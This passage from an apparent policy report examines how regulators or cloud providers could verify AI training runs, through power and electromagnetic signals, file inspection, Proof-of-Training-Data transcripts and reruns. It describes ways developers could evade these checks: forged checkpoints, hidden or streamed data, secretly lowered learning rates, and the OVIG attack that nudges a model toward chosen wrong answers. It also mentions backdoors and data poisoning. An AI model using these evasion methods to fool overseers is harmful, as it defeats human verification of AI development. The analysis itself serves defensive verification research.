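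Much of the evidence for workload classification comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues ran and labelled 3,430 training jobs there. The jobs covered 26 variants of neural network from ten families, including image classifiers and the language model BERT. The researchers recorded seven readings for each chip, including utilisation, temperature and power. One of their classifiers identified the variant from a minute of data with 93 percent accuracy.

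Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy above 95 percent by summarising each whole recording. Heim and colleagues cited this result in support of workload classification. The figure may somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy. Many jobs used several chips, and Weiss and colleagues split the data by chip recording, so the training and test sets could contain different recordings of the same job. The MIT researchers also ran the jobs themselves, all on one kind of chip.

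Newer work covers transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) sampled the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40 about seven times per second while it ran inference. Their classifiers identified the model's family with 95 percent accuracy for language models and 91 percent for vision models. They also distinguished the numbers of layers and attention heads (parallel units within each layer) without error among the configurations tested. The classifiers chose from models they had been trained to recognize.

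*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the electromagnetic emissions of five consumer graphics processors to reconstruct architectures that were new to its system. It identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and the settings of each layer with 94.0 percent accuracy.

These results suggest that a verifier could test a declared architecture. For example, a signal that repeats 48 times in each pass would contradict a declaration of 32 layers. A matching signal is weaker evidence, because other designs with the same sequence of matrix sizes might produce a similar one. The two newer studies observed inference on single processors. A large training run spreads its model over many chips, so a probe on one chip may pick up signals from only a few layers, or from a slice of each. None of these studies reconstructed the architecture of a model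 training on thousands of chips.

A signal that reveals a model's architecture also exposes a trade secret. Xiao and colleagues describe architecture as "a highly confidential asset", and developers of leading models often publish little about theirs. Such signals may reveal more than architecture. *Kraken* (2026) studies how to extract a network's weights from a graphics processor's emissions and extends the techniques to language models. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) warns that power and electromagnetic signals can expose a model's parameters or its input data.

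Slower readings are safer, but they can still reveal information about a customer's model. Rahman and Tajdari call their once-a-second readings privacy-preserving because collecting them requires no access to weights, training data or the run's settings. But Chaudhuri and colleagues inferred architectural details from power and temperature alone, at only seven readings per second. When they reported this to Nvidia, the company replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. A provider that followed this advice would lose the on-chip readings for the customers with the most to protect. If it installed fast external probes instead, its staff might be able to work out a customer's architecture from the recordings, and some providers compete with their customers in building models.

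## Letting the provider read customer code and data

The simplest way to verify workloads in detail is a law requiring customers to let their provider inspect training data, code and evaluation records when a rule depends on them. A person who opens the files can usually distinguish one dataset from another, which is hardly possible from power measurements. Heim and colleagues rejected such access as unacceptable, and the cryptographic and hardware designs exist largely to avoid it. Even with access, the file a provider inspects on its disks may not be the one the customer used.

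### What an inspector could learn

Direct access needs no new technology, since the files are normally on the provider's disks already. It could also show what the data contains, whereas a hash shows only whether a file is the one the developer committed to. In the earlier example of a developer with 600 billion tokens of English and 400 billion tokens of protein sequences, an inspector could open the file, count the sequences, and find the line in the training code that sets how many times each part is repeated. That would be enough to work out whether biology made up 40 or 67 percent of the training run. The inspector could also decide how to classify borderline cases, such as papers that quote sequences.

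Checking evaluations also requires judgement. If a developer reported that its model had passed a biosecurity test, an inspector could read the questions to see whether they covered dangerous laboratory work or only school-level biology.

Nobody could read a whole training set. Two trillion tokens of English are about 1.5 trillion words, which would take one person roughly 11,000 years to read at 250 words per minute without a break. A random sample is enough to estimate how much of the data is of a common type, but it would probably miss a small collection of dangerous material. If one passage in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 passages has about a 1 percent chance of containing any.

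Software can search the whole set instead. A small classifier with 100 million weights needs about two operations per weight for each token it reads:

2 × 10^8 operations per token × 2 × 10^12 tokens = 4 × 10^20 operations

At 34 percent utilisation, this takes about 330 H100 chip-hours, or roughly $1,600 at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed. Training a model with 7 billion weights on the same data takes about 200 times as much computing. Inspectors would then read only the passages the classifier flagged.

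### What cloud contracts already allow

Cloud contracts forbid providers from routinely inspecting customers' code and data. In its customer agreement, AWS promises not to "access or use Your Content except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services", with an exception for legal duties and binding government orders. The rest of the clause, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms of service, commits AWS to tell the customer about any such order unless the law forbids it. Microsoft's and Google Cloud's standard terms similarly allow each company to process customer data to provide the service and on the customer's instructions.

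A provider may already look at a customer's files if the customer consents (for example, when asking for help with a fault), if staff need access to keep the service running, or if the law compels the provider to look.

Because of the third exception, contracts are not much of an obstacle to a government. If a statute required inspection, a provider with terms like AWS's could comply without breaching them. But the existing exceptions are written for occasional access for a particular reason, whereas a verification law could require providers to inspect every large training run. Some systems, such as AWS's Nitro servers, also have no mechanism for the provider to access customers' code and data, and customers can encrypt stored files with keys that only they hold. A law would have to require providers to build such a mechanism and customers to hand over their keys.

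### Theft, rivalry and personal data

Inspection would increase the number of people who could steal a model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Training code and data recipes are smaller and might be just as useful to a competitor.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines a similar problem, the access that AI companies give outside evaluators. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, it identifies seven categories of risk, including model theft, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists after it should have ended. The study, which Google supported, did not cover regulators or cloud staff, but an intruder could misuse an inspector's password as easily as an evaluator's.

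Heim and colleagues thought providers' usual precautions for guarding these files would probably stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer also followed good security practice. They considered the same precautions "almost certainly inadequate" against well-resourced attackers such as state-backed hacking groups. Inspectors' accounts would give those groups more targets.

A law could limit the damage by restricting what each inspector sees. Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time. An inspector measuring the biological share of a dataset does not need the model's weights, and could work on an isolated machine that holds only the data and the relevant code. This would protect the weights well, but it would protect the data and code less because the inspector has to read them.

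Customers would have a particular reason to object if their provider also built AI models. Anthropic rents computing from Google and Amazon, which both develop their own models. A Google engineer who read Anthropic's training code could learn which data and methods worked, and use that knowledge later without copying any files. A separate inspection team, barred from working on the provider's own models, would reduce this risk. Anthropic would still have to trust Google to enforce the separation, and inspectors could later take jobs developing competing models.

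A provider that has invested in its customer gains when that customer progresses quickly. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warned that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They proposed whistleblower schemes and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. Where one company is both provider and customer, they suggested that the regulator might inspect it directly.

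Personal data raise a separate legal problem. Training sets collected from the web contain names, addresses and people's accounts of their illnesses, which laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protect. Heim and colleagues expected privacy law to interfere little with records about AI developers, because it protects individuals much more than companies. That reasoning applies to billing records but not to datasets that contain personal data.

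The GDPR allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law, so a US inspection rule would not by itself justify reading Europeans' data. The EU's highest court has also struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. However, if the developer may lawfully train on the data, a provider's brief look at a few hundred passages seems a small further intrusion. Protein databases, the main focus of the US reporting rule, also contain little personal information.

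### Customers who leave and governments that ask

Customers who dislike inspection can easily go elsewhere because they use cloud computers remotely. Heim and colleagues expected that if one country acted alone, some customers and providers would move to places with weaker rules, and that people running malicious or high-risk projects would have the most reason to move.

Heim and colleagues suggested that governments could agree on common standards, as they have against money laundering. The United States and its allies, which dominate the supply of advanced chips, could also refuse to export them to countries that stay outside the scheme. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that this could harm the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead.

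Neither measure would do much about small training runs. The 128 chips needed to reach the biological threshold in under four weeks fit in 16 eight-chip servers. A laboratory that wanted to avoid inspection could buy these servers and install them in its own building, without using a cloud provider.

Customers may also fear that a provider reading files for one government purpose will soon read them for others. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and companies to help with the country's intelligence work when directed. They also report that in 2022 the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Both governments see AI as strategically important, so each would be tempted to use inspections to learn about foreign models.

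In the United States, a company that searches files on the government's instructions can count as the government's agent, and constitutional limits on searches then apply. US law on child sexual abuse material partly avoids this difficulty because it requires online services to report such material when they learn of it, but does not require them to look for it. An AI inspection law would have to require providers to search.

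The law could require a judge's approval for each search, or limit the provider's report to a single answer, such as whether most of a dataset was biological. Heim and colleagues favoured having providers report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits would restrict what the government learns, but the provider's inspectors would still see any code or data they opened.

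### Why the files may not be enough

Even if a country settled all these objections and gave providers full access to their customers' storage, an inspector could describe the files accurately and still be wrong about the training run, for several reasons.

- The customer could store a harmless dataset with the provider and stream the real one from another company's servers. Two trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 8 terabytes. Spread over the five and a half days of the earlier example, that is about 17 megabytes per second, which an ordinary office connection could carry.
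- The training program could skip or repeat files according to a setting that an engineer types in at launch and never saves.
- A program could generate some of the data during training, so that no complete dataset ever existed on disk.
- The customer could delete files after training, before an inspector asked for them.

Records of evaluations are even easier to fake. An engineer could type the few lines of text needed to report that a model scored 12 percent on a weapons test. Including the test questions and answers would make the record more convincing, but a different model could have produced the answers.

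The provider could learn more by inspecting a job while it runs. If the provider's software controlled the machine, it could copy the memory at random moments to see which passages the program was processing. This would probably catch a customer that trained on hidden data for most of the run. But the copies would not prove that the program was learning from those passages, or that the resulting weights belonged to the model the customer later released. The provider would have to rerun part of the training to confirm both.

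Reviewing customers' code and data takes expertise that a cloud provider may not have. Its engineers know how to keep clusters running, but someone would also have to understand the customer's training code and judge whether a set of protein sequences was dangerous. Language models could do much of the initial review, but a customer could write code to mislead them, and a provider would want a specialist's opinion before accusing one of its largest customers of breaking the law.

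### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025, when it had to decide whether an Israeli military unit was breaking its terms of service. The case involved stored phone calls rather than model training, but the alleged breach depended on the contents of a customer's files, which Microsoft chose not to open.

In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a first review, in which the company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, or its AI products to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other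 companies' clouds.

On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio.

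The conversion from 11,500 terabytes to hours of audio assumes about 58 megabytes per hour. A storage record would look the same if the data were drone video or backups of office computers, and the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Their account of the contents came from people, including an intelligence source who said Microsoft's local managers were not supposed to know exactly what the project was. The source said the managers could easily guess, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

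Microsoft replied that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not working with it to store or process data.

Nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review, with help from technical consultants. On 25 September, the company's president sent staff the first findings in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), where he wrote that "we do not access our customers' content in this type of investigation". The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages.

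These records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. They included evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which contradicted the military's denial that Microsoft stored its data. Smith did not say the records showed what the recordings contained. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

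Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, without publicly establishing what was in the files. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. A supplier can put the burden of proof on its customer in this way, whereas a regulator that wanted to fine a developer for a false report would normally have to prove its case.

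The summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, Microsoft ended its own involvement but probably did not stop the project. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, presented the episode as evidence that technology companies can now limit government surveillance.

Microsoft's final findings, published in 2026, were the same as those of September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* objected that nobody had examined the contents of the data. Direct access would have met this criticism. An Arabic speaker who listened to a few hundred recordings could probably have told whether they were civilians' calls. But Microsoft would have been listening to the private conversations of people who had never agreed to it, and opening a foreign army's intelligence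 files.

It is also unclear who at Microsoft could have listened. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*, people familiar with the internal investigation said that it had looked into conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv. Several of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it. The staff who know a customer best and can most easily interpret its files may also be the least independent of it.

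The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had promised to examine national security contracts more closely before signing them. Microsoft has also added a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. None of the five changes it announced involves reading customers' content.

A provider could use the same approach to check a report about AI training. Its records might show that a customer had rented 128 chips for a month and stored a few terabytes, and an email to the support desk might mention protein sequences. That would justify further questions, but to learn more, the provider would need a source inside the customer's company, and it can't rely on a newspaper to find one each time.

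### Giving access to officials instead

Governments can leave the provider out and send their own officials to the developer, as the European Union's AI Act already allows. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

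For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It must give reasons and set a deadline, and it can appoint independent experts to conduct the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code.

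Article 92 doesn't mention training data. Source code would show how a developer's program selects and repeats files, but the Commission would probably have to use its broader power to request information to see the files themselves. The Act is more explicit about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It gives national authorities full access to the datasets used to develop those systems when their work requires it. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

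Officials do not sell AI models, so a developer has less reason to fear that they will pass its methods to a competing team. Officials can also question engineers and require explanations, which a cloud company would struggle to do with a paying customer. Theft remains a risk, and the worry about state misuse becomes more direct. A US company might hesitate to show its code to European officials, and a European company would have the same doubts about American ones.

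Governments also have few officials with the necessary skills. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government testing bodies, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. That rate might be enough to cover the 15 or fewer companies that the US Bureau of Industry and Security expected to exceed its general thresholds in 2024, but not every training run of 10^23 operations.

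The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would station government evaluators inside AI developers, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

An evaluator who works at the company could watch engineers start a training run, see which files the program loads and ask about anything odd the same day. This would counter several of the tricks that defeat an inspection of stored files. It would not reveal a run that the company started on rented chips and never mentioned. To detect such a run, the evaluator would need to compare the cloud providers' records of how much computing the company had used with the runs it had declared.

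## Checking a record of the training run

A developer that has opened its files to an inspector still has to show that those files produced the model. It can keep a detailed record of the training run and let a verifier rerun parts of it. The best-known scheme, Proof-of-Training-Data, detected most of the forgeries its designers tried, and its routine tests add only about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. But a developer can still add a little undeclared data without being detected, and the verifier has to see all the files and the full training record.

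### From proving ownership to proving what data went in

The idea began as a way to settle who owns a model. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, in which the owner logs checkpoints during training and the data used between them. A thief who copies only the finished weights has no such log. To test a log, the verifier checks that the starting weights look random and picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Jia and colleagues suggested picking the pairs between which the weights had changed most. For each pair, the verifier retrains from the first checkpoint on the logged data and checks whether the result is close to the second.

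Other researchers soon found ways to fool this check. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts Proof-of-Learning to scientific research, notes that forging a log that passes can take less work than training honestly.

Regulators have a harder problem than model owners. A thief wants to save money, so it has no reason to forge a training record if doing so costs more than training a new model. A developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to pay twice that much, and it knows the true record because it ran the training. Shavit defined this version of the problem in 2023 without claiming to solve it. In that proposal, the developer keeps a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier should be able to reject any transcript that differs substantially from the true one.

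Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, then built tools for checking the training data. Their protocol runs tests that take little computing on every part of the training run and retrains only a few parts. A government that instead repeated every developer's runs in full would use as much computing on audits as all the developers use on training. The results also would not match exactly, because chips round numbers and add them in varying orders, so two runs of the same training gradually diverge even when no one has cheated.

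### Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data

The protocol divides the run into segments, each ending in a checkpoint. It must first guard against two tricks from the Proof-of-Learning literature. A developer could choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model's, then claim that training on harmless data produced the finished model. A developer who knows the weights at some point in the run could also craft or reorder the data so that the next update moves them in any direction the developer chooses.

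Choi and colleagues remove both choices by deriving the run's random seed from the dataset:

seed = H(H(passage 1), H(passage 2), …, H(last passage), r)

H is a hash function. The developer picks r, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data more than once. Public programs turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the passages. The last passages in that order stay out of training and serve as a comparison set.

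Changing any passage changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the passages. The developer has to choose every passage before it knows when training will reach each one or what the weights will be then, so it cannot craft a passage for a particular point in training. It can try about 4.3 billion values of r, but these cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, since even 20 passages have more than 2 × 10^18. A verifier with the hashes of the passages can recompute the seed and check that the first checkpoint matches.

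This defence has no formal proof. Choi and colleagues argue informally that a developer would need an infeasible number of attempts to find permitted starting weights that training would turn into a chosen set of final weights. They acknowledge that data crafted to steer a model from any set of weights would defeat the defence, though nobody knew how to make such data when they wrote.

### Testing what each checkpoint has just learned

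The verifier next needs evidence that the developer really trained on the data it claims for each segment. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to whatever they have just read. They measured this with the model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts a passage:

memorisation of a passage = average loss on held-out passages − loss on that passage

Suppose that before a segment the model's average loss on held-out passages is 3.21 and its loss on one of the segment's passages is 3.20. Memorisation, the first loss minus the second, is 0.01. After the segment the two losses are 3.20 and 3.10, so memorisation is 0.10. The rise of 0.09 suggests that the model trained on the passage during the segment.

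In the experiments, memorisation of a segment's data peaked at the next checkpoint and then slowly faded. The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when weight updates are smaller.

A single passage is weak evidence, so the verifier tests many. To check the order of the data, it finds the median rise for passages from the whole training set, then counts how many passages from the claimed segment exceed it. If the developer used a different order, about half should exceed the median, and the probability that 65 or more out of 100 would do so by chance is about 0.2 percent.

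Another test looks for data that the developer claimed but left out. The verifier finds the rise that, say, 10 percent of held-out passages fall below. Passages the developer skipped should fall below that line just as often as held-out ones, which gives a limit:

share left out ≤ share of claimed passages below the line ÷ share of held-out passages below the line

If 2 percent of the claimed passages fall below the line, the developer could have left out at most 20 percent of the segment. A high figure does not prove that anything is missing, but it gives the verifier a reason to retrain that segment.

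The tests work on a 1 percent sample of the data. For each segment the verifier computes the equivalent of four such samples of losses, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of training on the same passage:

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the computing used for training

### Retraining a segment

Retraining costs extra. The verifier retrains segments that fail either test, segments in which the weights moved much further than in their neighbours, and some segments chosen at random. It loads the previous checkpoint, trains on the claimed data and compares the outcome with the reported checkpoint:

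reproduction error = distance from retrained to reported weights ÷ average distance that the two moved from the previous checkpoint

Distance here means straight-line distance in a space with one dimension for each weight. If the retrained and reported weights each moved 100 units and ended 2 units apart, the error is 0.02. The verifier accepts a segment if the error is below a tolerance that reruns of honestly reported training would almost always meet. Setting the tolerance too low could lead the verifier to accuse honest developers, while setting it too high could let a developer use undeclared data without being caught.

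### Which forgeries the tests exposed

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also tested parts of the method on Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers publish the exact order of the training data.

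| False transcript | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two training runs joined after the ninth checkpoint | Exposed. The weights jumped, and the model had no memory of the data before the join |
| Invented checkpoints, placed on a straight line between a real one and the finished model | Exposed. Loss on held-out data looked normal, but the checkpoints had not memorised their claimed data |
| 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data left out | Flagged, even at 5 percent |
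| One segment with 50 percent extra web text, or 5 percent extra computer code | Missed by the memorisation test, but the weights moved unusually far and retraining gave a different result |
| A modest amount of extra data in a few segments | Not exposed |

The test for omitted data worked on the larger Pythia models but did not give a useful limit for the smallest. A developer might also try to make invented checkpoints look genuine by briefly training each on its claimed data. Choi and colleagues expected this to change the weights enough to look suspicious, but they did not test it.

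The protocol is weakest at detecting training data that the developer leaves out of the record, because the verifier cannot test a model's memory of passages the verifier has never seen. If the developer adds such data throughout the run, retraining almost any segment should reveal it. If the developer adds a lot to one segment, the weights move further than usual, which draws attention. A small addition to a few segments escapes both checks. Choi and colleagues therefore say that the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. They also warn that a developer might reduce the unusual movement in the weights by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

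Small additions matter less when a rule concerns what most of the data is. A developer that described a mostly biological dataset as mostly English text would have to misstate a large share of it, and the discrepancy would appear in most of the transcript.

### How many segments to retrain

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier retrains k of them at random, then

chance of retraining at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

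If 5 percent of the segments are false, a verifier who retrains 60 segments chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to about 6 percent. In a run of 1,000 segments with one false, the verifier would have to retrain 950 to reach 95 percent.

These figures assume that retraining always exposes a false segment. If it does only half the time, the 95 percent figure falls to about 78 percent.

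Shorter segments let the verifier retrain more of them with the same computation, which raises its chance of finding a falsehood. Retraining 60 of 1,000 segments takes 6 percent of the computation used for training. If the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints instead, each segment is a tenth as long, and retraining 60 takes 0.6 percent. The verifier can then retrain 600 segments with the original 6 percent, which raises its chance of finding a falsehood that affects one in 1,000 segments from 6 to about 45 percent.

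More checkpoints take more storage. To resume training from a checkpoint, the developer has to save the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, about 12 bytes per weight in a common setup. For the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example, each checkpoint would take 84 gigabytes, and 10,000 of them would take 840 terabytes. To reduce storage, *SciCheck* has the scientist use a single combined hash to commit to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, then keep only the segments that the verifier draws for checking.

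### New attacks and repairs

Two studies from 2026 tested these ideas against more careful cheating. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers cheating by a cloud provider that a customer has paid to fine-tune a model. The provider follows the declared training but at each step makes a small change that pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

They tried this on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They targeted 100 predictions in which the model's first and second choices were nearly tied, and made the push as strong as each check would allow. The attack changed 86 percent of the predictions with no check, and the same percentage when the memorisation score was the only check. This experiment left out the seed and the retraining, so it does not show that the whole protocol would fail, but a verifier who relied on that score to choose segments would have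 no reason to choose these.

Retraining and measuring the distance between weights worked better on short segments than on long ones. On Qwen3, no attack succeeded when Su and colleagues compared the weights after every step. With segments of 100 steps, 13 percent succeeded, and with 2,000 steps, all of them did. On an image classifier, 60 percent succeeded even with single steps. Rounding differences build up during a long segment, so the tolerance has to be larger, and a cheater can exploit that. This complicates the sampling arithmetic, since the GPT-2 segments in the original experiments were 1,000 steps long.

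*OVIG* fixes this by comparing gradients, the corrections that a batch of data would make to each weight. After retraining a segment, the verifier uses the same batch to compute gradients at both the retrained and the reported weights, then compares the pattern of differences with a limit set by honest training on ten types of chip. This check detected all of the attacks, even with 2,000-step segments. When five verifiers each audited 5 percent of the segments, total computing rose by an estimated 14.3 percent for fine-tuning about 25 million of the model's weights. The limit might not hold after a large change of model, hardware or training method.

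Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, focused on undeclared additions. They compared their own system with the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues and found that the older test could not reliably detect added data. Their system records every update. Saving all the weights each time would take far too much space, so it saves a short fingerprint instead. It makes the fingerprint by projecting each matrix of weights onto a few fixed directions and hashing the result. A change that leaves the projection intact has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to notice on a rerun. Each record also includes a hash of the batch and a link to the previous record.

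The system reruns a random 1 percent of the updates while training continues. If the draws are independent and every rerun of a false update exposes it, the chance of detecting at least one of 300 false updates is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. With 10 false updates, it is about 10 percent. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training on two chips took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory.

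But the recorder runs on the developer's own machines. In the practical version, whether its record can be trusted depends on a scrambled program. Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot imitate or alter this program, though a well-funded developer with something to hide would have good reason to try.

An auditor can also check the run while it happens. In *PoTS* (2025), the auditor trains a model by the same recipe and compares it with the developer's model at the same training steps, to detect tampering before the run ends.

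### Why reinforcement learning falls outside the scheme

The seed works only if the developer has the dataset before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts are the training data, and they do not exist until the model produces them, so Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol.

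This gap was small in 2023, because developers of language models used reinforcement learning mainly as a short final stage to make chatbots more helpful. By 2026 they were using it heavily to train models to reason through hard problems, write software and work as agents. A verifier could confirm all the text used in a model's first stage of training and still miss the stage that gave it some of its most important skills. For example, a developer could train a model on ordinary text, as declared, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for designing better proteins.

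The protocol allows for data that arrives in instalments, such as each month's news. The developer hashes each instalment before training on it and derives a new seed to set its order. This works if the instalments are large enough to have a huge number of possible orders. In reinforcement learning, a batch of attempts may feed only one or a few updates, so shuffling it offers little protection. The developer also knows the current weights, so it could write attempts that steer the model, then claim the model produced them. To rule this out, the verifier would have to rerun the model as well as the training and check whether the model produces the same attempts.

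### Keeping the transcript secret

A transcript contains the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see all of it and will keep it safe, so most of the objections to letting a provider read customers' files also apply to their protocol. Su and colleagues also leave privacy to future work.

Shavit proposed a remedy, an isolated cluster that both sides trust. It would work as follows:

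1. During training, the developer gives the verifier only hashes of the data, settings and checkpoints.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to check.
3. The developer loads the real files for those segments onto the cluster, which has no outside connection and no permanent storage.
4. The cluster hashes the files, compares the hashes with the earlier ones and retrains the segments.
5. The only result that leaves the cluster is "passed" or "failed".

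The same cluster could then measure what share of the data is biological, or test the final weights on an agreed benchmark. Retraining needs the right model code, so it also checks the declared architecture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that rerunning part of a training run at a mutually trusted data centre could verify practically all of its properties.

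A cloud provider could host the trusted cluster, since it owns the same type of chips as the customer rented, but a customer that distrusts its provider would want someone else to help guard it. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters among the remaining tasks, along with developing tests for code and data designed to fool partial reruns. Zero-knowledge proofs, the subject of the next section, would not need such a cluster.

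A small cluster is enough to check a small run. The 7-billion-weight model took 512 H100s about five and a half days to train, so 64 H100s could retrain 60 of its 1,000 segments in under three days. For the 90-day run on 60,000 chips, retraining a single segment would take those 64 chips about 84 days. To shrink the task, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer retrain the chosen segment on its own cluster, saving many more checkpoints along the way, and that the verifier check a few of the short stretches between them. If there were 1,000 stretches, each would take the 64 chips about two hours. If the original segment was false, the developer would have to hide the discrepancy in one or more of these stretches.

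Even a perfect check establishes only where one set of weights came from. The developer could train those weights further in secret and sell the result. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a way for the cloud provider to help prevent this. A public trust would supply training data and use Proof-of-Learning to check that a developer used nothing else. The trust would then send the provider a hash of the approved weights, and the provider would refuse to run a model whose weights do not match. The provider could do this without learning anything about the data, but the plan fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware.

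### Whether tests on the finished model could replace the transcript

A verifier could avoid transcripts if it could infer the training data from the finished model. Membership inference tests try to determine whether a particular passage was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it better than comparable passages. The verifier needs no checkpoints or cluster for retraining, and some tests require only sending queries to the model.

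The evidence in a finished model is weaker, however. Memorisation peaks just after the model reads a passage and then fades, so a passage from early in training may have left little trace by the end. Liu and Sharma cite 2025 work by Kuditipudi and colleagues as evidence that language models still retain the rough order of their training data. But anyone using that order as evidence must already know it, which again requires a record from the developer.

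Comparable passages are also hard to find. A model may predict a passage well because the passage is simple or resembles many others. If the suspected passages are older than the comparison set, the model may do better on them because it was trained on more text from that period. Testing thousands of passages together can turn a faint signal into a strong one, but it magnifies these biases just as much. Researchers are still working on fair tests, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark designed to control for these differences.

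Someone who controls the dataset can make the signal stronger by planting markers. Chan and colleagues suggest that their data trust add secret pairs of inputs and responses to the files it gives out. A model that gives the secret responses to those inputs has almost certainly trained on the files. Chan and colleagues cite research in which altering 0.01 percent of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. But the markers would still work if a developer also trained on its own files, so they can't show that it used only the marked ones.

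All these tests check for passages that the verifier already has. Liu and Sharma point out that a model may have memorized its declared data and still have been trained on undeclared data. A verifier with no copy of a private collection of pathogen sequences would not know what to test for. It would also find it hard to work out how often each passage was used in training, which it would need to know to decide whether a training run was "primarily" biological.

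Ordinary benchmarks are even less sensitive. Su and colleagues manipulated an image classifier so that it misclassified all ten pictures they had chosen. Its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent, too small a change to arouse suspicion.

Membership tests are more useful for contradicting a developer's account than for confirming it. If a developer says it never trained on a database, but its model completes the database's secret markers word for word, the verifier has good grounds to demand the transcript.

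## Proving facts about training with zero-knowledge proofs

To rerun part of a training run, a verifier must either see the files or trust a cluster that loads them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both by showing cryptographically that a statement about hidden data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could use one to prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset, and the cloud provider could check the proof in seconds without opening any files.

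At the speeds researchers have measured so far, proving every step of a language model's training would probably take hundreds of times as much computing as the training itself. A method from October 2026 needs much less computing because it proves only how the finished model performs on a test, but it doesn't prove anything about the training data.

### One training step as a set of equations

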